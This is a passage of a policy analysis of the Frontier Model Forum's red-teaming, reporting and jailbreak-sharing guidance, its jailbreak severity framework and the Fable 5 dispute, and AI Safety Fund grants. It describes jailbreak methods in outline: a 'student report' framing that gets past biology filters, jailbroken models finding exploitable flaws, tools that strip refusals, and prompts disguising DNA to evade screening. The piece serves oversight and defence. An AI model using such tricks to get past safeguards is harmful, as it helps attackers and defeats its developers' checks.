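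This is a sensible compromise for a benchmark with hundreds of similar questions. It is harder to apply to red teaming, where the most informative prompt may be the one that broke the safeguards. The Forum also doesn't say how large the public part should be or who should choose it, so a firm could publish its best questions and hide the weak ones.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) gives more detailed advice for biological tests, including red teaming. The Forum wants firms to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that this won't help an attacker or draw attention to a dangerous idea.

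| Tier | Who sees the information | What it normally includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1: public | Everyone | The research question, field of biology, general method, testers' expertise and limitations; usually the models tested, sample tasks, method of analysis and main findings |
| 2: trusted networks | Relevant government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, key vendors and third-party facilitators | The full threat model, detailed methods and results, and an outline of how testers increased the model's abilities |
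| 3: private | The developer and, where the information affects their decisions, deployers, evaluators and national security bodies | Specific weaknesses, training data and private datasets |

Some of these items can move between tiers depending on the test results. If a test reveals a weakness that attackers could exploit, the Forum advises against publishing the findings until the developer has fixed the weakness. If a model crosses a capability threshold, researchers may publish little more than an overall risk level. The Forum notes that some experts want more openness when a developer claims a model lacks a dangerous ability, since outsiders need to check that claim.

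These rules make sense for security, but under them the public may learn the least about the tests with the worst results. The rules also leave the developer to decide how hazardous its own results are.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Researchers from outside the AI companies wrote it with feedback from 23 experts, some of them at frontier developers. Its 28 criteria cover matters such as the threat model, the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the uncertainty of the results and how human experts performed. A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all.

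Under STREAM, a developer can also leave out hazardous details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and includes that body's statement in its report. Readers then don't have to take the developer's word for details they can't see. A high score shows only that a report is informative, because STREAM doesn't measure whether the test was good or the model is safe.

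Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. They chose these reports partly for being among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria they assessed were each met, in full or in part, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. For instance, none included a sample question from its chemical and biological benchmarks, although only weeks or months earlier the Forum had recommended publishing one.

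Missing details can change what a result seems to mean. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59 per cent on a virology test, the same as the older o1, which suggested no progress. But OpenAI had used an easier format, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's designers used a harder format that required every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached the limit of what it could measure.

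### What would a reader learn about Curlew?

Suppose an outside red team attacks Curlew after the firm has added its filters. Eight biologists try 40 harmful tasks over two weeks. They get expert-level help with nine of them by presenting each request as a correction to a student's laboratory report. The table shows what the public would learn if the firm followed each set of advice. STREAM's criteria were not written for red teaming, so the last column assumes the firm adapts them.

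| Information | July 2024 advice | Reporting tiers | STREAM, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 tasks | Some of them | A harmless example, if the results allow | An example, and whether it was typical |
| Nine successes | Not specified | A general finding, after the firm has fixed the weakness | The success rate and its uncertainty |
| The student-report trick | Probably hidden | Nothing at first; perhaps more after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months | Nothing, but an independent body could confirm that it had seen the details |
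| The result that would have changed the firm's conclusion | Not specified | Not specified | Stated, including whether the firm had set it in advance |

The last row is the most useful to a sceptical reader, because the Forum sets no pass mark of its own and doesn't ask firms in its two briefs to publish theirs. STREAM does ask for this, but McCaslin and colleagues caution that its criteria are not sufficient for red teaming. A good report on Curlew would also need to include how long the biologists had worked and how skilled they were at attacking AI models, because a better team might have succeeded 20 times.

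### What do the member firms tell each other?

The student-report trick might also work on other companies' models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, published by the Frontier Model Forum on 28 March 2025, announced a voluntary arrangement for sharing such discoveries. The arrangement covers weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. At that stage, only member firms could take part.

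Ten days earlier, the Forum had put information about specific weaknesses in its most private tier and said firms should not share it even within trusted networks. The two documents are compatible if another developer needs to know about a jailbreak to protect its own model, since the private tier allows disclosure to people whose decisions depend on the information. But the Forum did not explain how the tiers and the agreement fit together.

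In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that its members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the arrangement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. It planned to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies.

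The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) adds rules for using what the firms share. Recipients may use the information for nine safety and security purposes, one of which is to improve evaluations, including red-teaming exercises. Sharing is voluntary, but if the firm behind Curlew were a member, it could send the trick to the other members, whose red teams could try it on their own models.

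The Forum distinguishes this exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies the authorities about a specific event, usually because the law requires it. It warns against rules that would require firms to report a weakness once they share it with other firms, because firms would then share less. That concern is reasonable, especially for early warnings that have not led to harm, but without such a duty, several developers could know about a serious jailbreak while regulators did not. The Forum does say a developer may brief a government agency voluntarily, for example on early findings from internal red teaming, and that it is exploring ways to share information with governments.

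Confidentiality is necessary because publishing a list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. In written testimony to the US Congress in June, Meserole (2026) distinguished the information on the Forum's public website from its private channel for weaknesses and threats. The public can read the categories and permitted uses, and knows from the May brief that all six members took part in the pilot, but it cannot verify the benefits. The Forum says that sharing has led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but neither the February update nor the May brief includes the number of jailbreaks shared, the time taken to fix one, or an example of a model that became safer as a result. The Forum could publish yearly totals without revealing how any attack works.

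## How does the Forum rate the jailbreaks that testers find?

Red teams that attack a model's safeguards usually find a way through. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives two examples. In the first, with results from January 2026, red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's defences over more than 1,700 hours. They found some narrow jailbreaks but no universal jailbreak, which would work for many different requests. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Forum's member firms also send each other jailbreaks, so a security team may have a long list and have to decide what to fix first.

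In November 2026 the Forum released Version 1.0 of a rating system for jailbreaks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four categories: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The first two cover what the jailbreak unlocks, and the other two cover how readily an attacker could use it. Assessors score a successful jailbreak in each category and combine the scores into a tier.

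The announcement doesn't list the levels in each category or the cut-offs between tiers, and it doesn't set a deadline or required response for any tier. The Forum says it wants to help firms compare findings and deal with the most dangerous ones first. It worries that without a common method, firms will patch minor problems before serious ones.

The framework covers only cyber attacks. Even if the biologists who got past Curlew's filters with a fake student report had worked for a Forum firm, they would have had no equivalent scale for rating their jailbreak. Each rating also applies to a single jailbreak, not to the model, so a firm that learned from a safeguard evaluation that its product had two serious jailbreaks would still have to decide for itself whether to release it. A firm could also have few jailbreaks to rate because it barely tested its product.

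### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The need for a common scale became urgent in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its Mythos model, which was very good at hacking. According to CNAS, US officials heard within days that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5. The researchers had reportedly got it to find software flaws and write code to exploit them.

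On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls restrict foreigners' access to a technology, and this order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, even those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model.

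Anthropic and the administration disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and said it had received only "verbal evidence". The administration stressed that the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". The mere existence of a jailbreak could hardly have been the issue, because Anthropic had already reported in Fable 5's model card that the UK AI Security Institute had found one within hours.

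Anthropic then tested whether other models could reproduce the same demonstrations. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, several less capable ones could, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, a result that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified.

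On 30 June Anthropic announced that Fable 5 would return and proposed that the industry agree on a severity scale for jailbreaks. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 3 July that the model was available worldwide again and that Anthropic had published a draft of the scale.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic wrote the draft with partners in Glasswing, its cybersecurity programme. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all members of the Forum, were among them. The draft has four axes that match the Forum's categories almost exactly:

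| Forum's category | Anthropic's axis | What scores high in the draft | What scores low in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Capability gain | Work at an expert's level, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | Nothing beyond what existing tools provide |
| Capability scope | Breadth of capability gain | The same technique works for many targets or kinds of attack | It works on a single software flaw |
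| Ease of deployment | Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, perhaps on the first try | The user needs many attempts and great skill with language models |
| Ease of discovery | Discoverability | The technique is already public | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization refer to different kinds of skill. Suppose a jailbreak gets excellent attack code out of a model, but only for someone who has spent years manipulating chatbots. It would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponization. The quality of the model's answers also affects the capability gain score. If the model produces ten supposed flaws and only one is real, the attacker needs the expertise to tell which, so the gain is smaller.

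Assessors add up the four scores to get an overall level. The levels run from None (CJS-0, for Cyber Jailbreak Severity) through Low, Medium and High to Critical (CJS-4), and Anthropic intends each one to be several times as serious as the level below. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

Assessors can raise the level set by the total score but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising it when the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, when no fix is likely soon, or when several jailbreaks are more dangerous together.

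The Forum's version almost certainly descends from this draft, given the four categories and the firms involved, although the announcement doesn't credit it. The announcement also doesn't mention the rule about zero capability gain or the ban on lowering a level. The clearest change is in who supports the scale. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the Forum supportive statements, and Anthropic's statement credited security experts from across the member companies. Meta is the only member firm without a statement, which is weak evidence of disagreement.

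### Scoring an example

Anthropic illustrates its draft with Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021, in software used by a huge number of websites and company systems. Anthropic imagines that somebody had jailbroken an AI model that month and used it to find the flaw. The capability gain would have been high because no other tool could have found it at the time. If the jailbreak worked only for Log4Shell, it would have scored zero for breadth, but assessors could still have raised the final level because the flaw was so serious.

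The same jailbreak would drop to CJS-0 today. The model would do exactly what it did before, but every security scanner can now detect Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be zero.

As a second example, with invented numbers, suppose a red team gets Curlew to write working attack code for several kinds of software flaw. Each axis is scored from 0 to 4, and the scores are added. A total of 1 to 4 is Low, 5 to 8 Medium, 9 to 12 High and 13 to 16 Critical.

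| Axis | Only the red team knows | Somebody posts it online | A free tool can then do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 2 | Not scored |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 | Not scored |
| Total | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| Level | Medium | High | None |

At first the jailbreak speeds up experienced hackers (3), works for several kinds of flaw (3) and takes some skill to use (2). The red team needed months to find it and has told only the firm (0). When somebody posts it online, one score changes and the level rises from Medium to High. The firm then has good reason to hurry, since many more people can try the jailbreak.

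The last column shows a sharper jump. If the free tool could do only part of what Curlew does, the assessors might lower the capability gain from 3 to 1. The total would then be 10, and the level would still be High. But if they decided the tool was just as good, the capability gain would be 0 and the level would fall to None. Under these cut-offs, two assessors who differ by one point on capability gain could rate the jailbreak three levels apart.

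Anthropic and the government were arguing about something very close to this point in June. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, which would put the Fable 5 jailbreak at or near CJS-0 on Anthropic's own scale. It is fair to ask whether a capability is already available elsewhere, though a cynical reader might conclude that Anthropic had turned its defence into a scoring rule. CNAS, which has no model to protect, also wants assessors to ask this, and the Forum raised the same question about marginal risk in 2024, but the problem is that the whole rating can depend on the answer.

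The score also depends on which tools the assessors compare the jailbreak against. Suppose five firms release models that are equally good at hacking, and each model has a jailbreak. Each firm could point to the other four and say that its own jailbreak adds nothing. All five jailbreaks would score zero, even though together they had made a dangerous ability available to anyone. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "publicly deployed resources", which leaves it unclear whether another firm's jailbroken model counts. A sensible rule would exclude other firms' jailbroken models from the comparison.

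Other scoring systems avoid this problem by leaving out the comparison. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI models, uses a published formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of AI companies, models and forbidden subjects that the jailbreak works on, and fidelity is the quality of the answers it gets. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 80 per cent. It scores 6.95 out of 10. If the technique could not be adapted to other subjects, the third term would be zero and the score would fall to 4.95.

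Two people using this formula would probably get similar results, because most of the inputs are counts. But the formula doesn't measure how much the answers help an attacker. A perfect jailbreak that works on one model out of ten, at one company out of five, and for a single subject would score only 3.65, even if it gave attackers something they could get nowhere else. Anthropic and the Forum do consider how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, which makes their ratings more useful but harder to assign consistently.

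### What carries over from software flaws?

Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that CVSS belongs to a non-profit called the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, and that CVSS scores take into account how easily attackers can exploit a flaw and how much damage they could do.

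The Forum's categories are divided in roughly the same way. Capability gain and scope cover the damage, and ease of deployment and discovery cover how easily someone could cause it. The main benefit is also the same, a shared shorthand, which Anthropic and the US government lacked in June. When a researcher tells a company that a flaw is a 9.8, both know that it is urgent, even if they have never spoken before.

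Other features of CVSS don't transfer so well. A good patch removes a software flaw from a particular piece of code, but people can usually reword a jailbreak. Resilient Cyber describes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. So assessors need to decide when a reworded jailbreak needs its own rating. The comparison with other tools is also peculiar to jailbreaks. A serious flaw in one company's database doesn't become less serious because a competitor's database has it too, but a jailbreak's rating can fall whenever another firm releases a better model. Firms would therefore have to date their ratings and redo them from time to time.

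CVSS has also disappointed many of its users. For years US government agencies had to fix flaws by deadlines based largely on CVSS scores. But the scores don't measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw, or whether attackers can reach the affected computer. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing what to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those rules with a method based on more of the circumstances. Another system estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and can give the same protection for about an eighth of the work.

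A jailbreak rating could go wrong in the same way. Resilient Cyber points out that the same technique is far more dangerous against an AI agent that controls a company's servers than against a customer service chatbot. Neither Anthropic's axes nor the Forum's categories cover what the jailbroken system can reach. CNAS comes a little closer with its own four-part scale, under which assessors would judge whether a jailbreak still works when the model acts as an agent over a long task. They would also judge how many kinds of request the technique works for, how dangerous the answers are and how many people could obtain the technique.

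Unlike most software companies, an AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can search its records for people using a jailbreak. Evidence of real attacks would be a valuable addition to the four categories, because CVSS scores were a poor guide without it.

CNAS also goes further than the Forum on what should follow from a rating. It wants the US government to match its response to the risk, with options ranging from patching the jailbreak to limiting access to users with verified identities to taking the model offline. It doesn't specify which score should lead to which response. Still, if officials had committed to such a list before June, Anthropic would have had some idea of what to expect.

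### Would two assessors agree?

The Frontier Model Forum has not yet shown that different assessors would reach similar ratings. It plans to keep testing Version 1.0 on a range of jailbreaks to find out whether they do, and whether the ratings reflect real differences in risk. Both tests are necessary because five assessors might all rate a jailbreak Medium after making the same mistake about what attackers can already do.

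Assessors will find it harder to agree when they have a stake in the rating. A member firm could use the framework to rate a jailbreak of its own model, when it would benefit from a low score, or of a competitor's model, when it would benefit from a high one. This is a realistic possibility, because the Fable 5 episode began with a report by Amazon's researchers about Anthropic's model. Anthropic's ban on lowering the final level offers some protection, but a firm that wanted a low rating could argue for a low capability gain at the start.

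Resilient Cyber doubts that the AI companies should own such a scale, because software companies that scored their own flaws would face the same questions about credibility. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security weaknesses, which is already developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The writer has a stake in that project as a founding member. Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and US government agencies, so moving the scale there would take the final say away from the companies without shutting them out.

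The Forum is accepting public comments on the framework until 21 December 2026. Its account of how it writes its guidance on frameworks includes no such stage. The Forum will review the comments "in consultation with our members" and add what it considers relevant to the next version.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic has opened a programme for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. A company without such a channel may never get to rate a dangerous jailbreak that an outsider has found.

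It should at least be fairly easy to test whether different raters agree. The Forum could give the same 20 jailbreaks to security teams from each member firm and to a few outsiders, hide which company's model each one came from as far as possible, and publish how far apart the ratings were. It would not have to reveal how any of the jailbreaks worked. The results would also show whether firms consistently rated their own models' jailbreaks lower than everyone else did.

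## What red-teaming research has the AI Safety Fund paid for?

In October 2023, the Forum published its first definition of red teaming and announced the AI Safety Fund, which would give more than $10 million to outside researchers. The fund's main purpose was to pay for new evaluations of AI models and new ways of red teaming them. It has since awarded about $9.2 million in 23 grants. Most of the easily traced results are benchmarks, and only one of the eleven projects in the latest round is clearly about red teaming.

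The Frontier Model Forum called the fund "an important part of fulfilling" a commitment its founders had made at the White House earlier in 2023, to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their systems. Grants can help researchers find flaws, but they do much less for reporting, because a researcher with a new jailbreak still needs a company willing to accept the report.

### Who pays, and who chooses the projects?

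The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from four philanthropic donors: Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum has not published how much each gave, so outsiders can't tell whether most of it came from the companies or the philanthropists. At the launch, the Packard Foundation intended to give money but had not formally committed it, according to a footnote in OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). The Forum now describes the fund as a $12 million initiative and does not list Amazon or Meta among the donors.

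The Meridian Institute, a US non-profit consultancy, initially ran the fund, with support from an advisory committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. The first round had no open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, the money went to "solicited grantees", meaning researchers the fund had approached.

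The second round was open to anyone who qualified. In November 2024, the AI Safety Fund published requests for proposals on cybersecurity (*RFP*, 2024) and biosecurity (*RFP*, 2024). The cybersecurity request invited work on realistic tests of hacking ability and on uplift studies. Both requests offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. A month later, a request on AI agents and synthetic media (*RFP*, 2024) offered up to $500,000.

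Red teaming had been half of the fund's stated purpose but was a small part of these calls. The term appeared only in the biosecurity call, under one of its six topics, which was whether a model could help someone hide work on a biological weapon. Elsewhere the fund mostly asked for benchmarks, uplift studies and better safeguards.

On 12 May 2025, before it had announced the winners, the Meridian Institute (2025) said it was closing because of a financial crisis, which it blamed on a shrinking pipeline of work and the funding environment for US non-profits. The Forum took over the fund and announced the new grants that December, more than ten months after the last deadline. It said the projects had come through "a rigorous review process" but didn't say who made the final choice.

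### Why only released models?

In the first round, the fund paid only for research on "deployed versions" of general-purpose models. The calls on cybersecurity and agents had a similar condition. This is practical because researchers can start with the access any customer has, without waiting for a developer's permission, and their results apply to models that people are using.

But the condition excludes unreleased models, copies from partway through training, and the low-refusal versions that developers keep for their own tests. For closed models, that rules out most of what the Forum calls maximal capability evaluation, which takes place before the developer adds safeguards. Grantees can still do this kind of testing on models with downloadable weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards after release. The condition also means that grantees can discover a dangerous ability only after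 the public has the model.

In the second round, the fund let biology applicants also study applications of frontier models and specialised tools for biological design, and it asked for safeguards that would survive tampering in open-weight models.

### The two rounds

The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, an average of about $333,000 each. According to the Frontier Model Forum's annual report, these projects focused on biosafety evaluations, methods of dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive AI behaviour. The report describes only two of the 12 projects, both about biology, so readers can't work out from it what share went to red teaming.

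The second round drew over 100 proposals and gave $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $473,000 each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists all 11. The right-hand column below classifies each project by its title, because the Forum published no descriptions.

| Recipient | Subject | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks | Red teaming |
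| FAR.AI | The "safety-adversary gap" in language models | Close to red teaming |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm | Capability evaluation |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks of agents that can operate a computer | Capability evaluation |
| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI-driven design of experiments | Capability evaluation |
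| Nemesys Insights | ICS, which probably stands for industrial control systems | Benchmark and uplift study |
| Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity with and without AI | Uplift study |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that look for scheming by agents | Oversight |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Overseeing networks of agents | Oversight |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting biological threats that mimic proteins | Defence |
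| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of agents | Study of agent behaviour |

How much of this research counts as red teaming depends on which of the Forum's definitions one uses. Perhaps seven of the eleven projects would qualify under the broad 2023 definition, which covers any structured probing for harmful capabilities. Only one or two would qualify under the later, narrower definitions. Even Faculty's project might not qualify under the April 2025 definition, because that definition has experts simulating the attacks and Faculty's attacks are automated.

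The Forum hasn't published the size of individual grants. If it kept to the $600,000 limit for biosecurity projects, Faculty received at most 12 per cent of the round.

### What did the researchers produce?

The best-known result is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum presented it as one of two benchmarks completed earlier that year with the fund's support. It has 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, with original photographs and microscope images. The kind of help that matters here is working out why an experiment has failed, which a typical benchmark of textbook knowledge would not measure.

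This is the virology test whose harder format showed o3 ahead of o1 when OpenAI's own scores had shown them level. OpenAI had helped pay for the project. The result is probably the best single argument for the fund, because outsiders who have their own benchmark can check a developer's results without needing a grant from that developer each time.

Developers still use the test, though sometimes only part of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for the text-only questions, omitting 172 of the 279 in the version it used because they need images. Experts scored 21.1 per cent on the remaining questions. The report cautions that the test measures relevant knowledge of virology, not the ability to carry out a biological attack from start to finish.

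The other benchmark from June 2025 deals with bacteria. Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, divided the path to a biological attack into stages and wrote roughly 1,000 prompts to find which stages a model might help with. The prompts are fixed, so they don't adapt to a model's answers, but a red team could use them to decide where to start.

The Forum said in June, and again in its annual report, that the dataset and papers were awaiting a review for hazardous information. At least one paper has come out since, the first part of a series on the benchmark's design, by Ackerman and colleagues (2025). *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI agents for biology, cites it.

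SecureBio also received a second-round grant to test agents, and one of its later papers closely matches the grant's description. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models, equipped with software tools, on three tasks: designing DNA fragments that could be joined together, disguising fragments so that a DNA supplier's safety screening would miss them, and writing instructions for a laboratory robot. A program checked the answers, rather than another model.

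Every agent beat the median human expert on all three tasks. The experts' average scores were 33, 22 and 20 per cent, while the best models got perfect scores on the fragment and robot tasks. In a follow-up, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions for three real experiments, while a person passed on photographs and error messages. All three experiments produced the intended DNA.

The comparison with people is less impressive given the conditions the experts worked under. Between 9 and 13 experts attempted each task, for at most five hours and $200, without help from AI. A specialist with a full week would probably have done better. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that the agents were at least competent at work that needs both biology and programming.

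The screening task shows what a fixed test and ordinary access can miss. Liu and colleagues worded the prompt to conceal its malicious purpose, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. That is good news about their safeguards, though it doesn't show how well the models could do the task if somebody got past the refusals. A red team could have tried to find out. Testing a low-refusal version would have measured this more directly, but the fund's condition about deployed models generally keeps grantees from studying one.

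It is unclear how much of *ABC-Bench* the fund paid for. Anthropic and OpenAI were already reporting results from its tasks in 2025, but the Forum did not announce SecureBio's second grant until December of that year, so the grant may have funded later work on the existing benchmark.

There is similar uncertainty about the grant to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, for measuring the "safety-adversary gap". Five months before the Forum announced the grant, FAR.AI had released *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which appears to address the same problem. The toolkit removes a model's safeguards, either by retraining it or by suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing. It then compares the model before and after on multiple-choice questions, willingness to answer harmful requests, and writing quality. Testers need to measure writing quality because crude removal methods can leave a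 model that agrees to everything but produces nonsense.

This method is closer to red teaming than the benchmarks are, since the testers do what an attacker would. It works only on models whose weights are available, because the researchers have to change the model.

Faculty does not appear to have published any results from the one project with red teaming in its title. Most of the other second-round grants have no obvious published results either. Results may appear soon, since the fund awarded the money in November 2025 and allowed up to a year for the research. First-round grantees have had longer to publish, and the Forum promised in 2024 that research outcomes would be available on the fund's website. But Meridian has closed, and the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page has a short list of news items and no collection of results.

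### Is the fund large enough to matter?

The AI Safety Fund is small for an industry body whose members include some of the world's richest companies. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, according to Cummings (2026) in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*. That is more than half of what all the AI Safety Fund's donors have contributed. The British project has about three times as much money, though it pays for research on making AI behave as intended, not mainly for testing. Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, expected to distribute $19.86 million in a single grant round in 2024, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024).

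The developers' spending on their own testing would be a more useful comparison, but they don't appear to publish it. As a rough guide, the trial with 153 novices, which the Forum supported alongside the fund's grants, cost $1.9 million, more than three times the largest grant on offer in the second round.

Small grants can be enough for a benchmark, and it makes sense for several companies to fund one together, since they all need the same virology questions and would gain little from writing their own. The fund's grants are also larger than some public ones, such as those from the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, which offered up to £200,000 per project from a total of £8.5 million. But grants of this size won't pay for expert red teams to attack every new model, and a benchmark from 2025 becomes less informative each year as models improve.

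The fund probably has little money left. The two rounds total $9.2 million, although the Forum's executive director puts the amount allocated at "more than $10m", perhaps because he includes other costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that deal with urgent bottlenecks in AI safety and security. It has not announced another open call.

The fund has had more visible influence on what developers report than on the Forum's guidance. OpenAI's reporting has included the virology test, and the Forum promotes the test in its annual report. But when the Forum announced its jailbreak rating system in November 2026, it mentioned no research paid for by the fund.

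### How much control do the funders have?

The fund stated in all three of its second-round calls that it "is independent of its funders" and that critical views of them would not rule out a proposal. It also had a conflict-of-interest policy. The claim of independence was reasonable while Meridian was in charge, although the fund's advisers included company experts.

The claim is harder to defend now that the Forum manages the fund directly, because the Forum's operating board consists of staff from its member firms, four of which are donors. A notice on the fund's former website presented the change as an advantage, citing the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers". That connection may well help the Forum pick projects that developers will use, but it is also the reason to worry that a project likely to embarrass a member would struggle to get money.

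No published evidence shows that the companies have blocked a proposal or a finding. They are more likely to influence the research through the choice of subjects and the limits on access. A grantee can test a released model for dangerous knowledge of biology, but the fund has not offered anyone the chance to examine how a member firm decided to release it. The companies may also have some control over publication. The fund prefers open results but accepts limits where openness could cause harm, and the Forum has not said who reviews a finding like the bacterial benchmark for hazards, or whether that reviewer can refuse publication.

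Grantees may also depend on member firms for other work. Nemesys Insights, for example, tested a model for Amazon in 2025, as *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes. Nemesys gave the model 120 biology prompts. The model refused 17 per cent outright and partly deflected another 18 per cent. It answered the other 78 directly, including 44 that experts had said it should definitely not answer. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's critical threshold for biological threats. Amazon published this unflattering result, which suggests that a tester with ties to the industry can still report bad news, at least when the news isn't bad enough to stop a release.

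The Forum could easily reduce the doubts by publishing each donor's share, the names of the people who choose the projects and a list of what every grant produced. Handing project selection back to an outside body would reduce them more. Member firms evidently accept this arrangement elsewhere, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic all support the Alignment Project, which a government institute runs.

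## Is the guidance a standard?

The Forum's guidance could be a standard even though the tested firms helped write it. Companies have already written a standard for something very close to red teaming. The major card companies created PCI DSS, a security standard that a pharmacy chain must follow if it takes card payments online. Testers must attack the chain's payment systems at least once a year and after any significant change. Assessors check that this has happened, and a chain that falls short can face fines or lose the right to accept cards.

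### Five tests

Five questions help tell a standard from advice. Are the requirements specific enough that a firm could fail to meet them? Can outsiders comment on a draft before the publisher finalizes it? Can anyone check whether a firm conforms? Does the publisher revise the document as things change? Does a firm that falls short face any consequences?

PCI DSS does well on most of these, though its drafts go to participating companies and assessors instead of the public. The consequences can be commercial instead of legal. Many international standards are voluntary, but a company that fails an audit can lose a certificate its customers want to see.

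| Test | Red-teaming brief, 2023 | Recommendations, 2024 | Technical reports, 2025 | Jailbreak framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specified requirements | No: a definition and four examples | Partly: two steps are "essential", but there are no amounts or pass marks | No: "emerging practices rather than prescribed standards" | Partly: a scoring method, but no required response to a score |
| Open process | No public comment stage announced | None announced; interviews and workshops with member firms' experts | None announced; mainly member firms' practice | Partly: public comments, then a review "in consultation with our members" |
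| Way to check conformity | None | None | None | None yet, but the Forum plans to test whether raters agree |
| Upkeep | No new edition by summer 2026 | No new edition by summer 2026 | No new editions, but a report on cyber risks followed in February 2026 | Version 1.0, with another version planned |
| Consequences | None | None | None | None |

None of the documents passes all five tests, and the Forum doesn't claim otherwise. The phrase about "emerging practices" comes from the Forum's August 2025 report on outside testers. In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Forum adds that any other method that rigorously links evidence to conclusions about safety "may be equally valid". A firm can hardly fail this requirement, because it decides for itself whether its method is rigorous.

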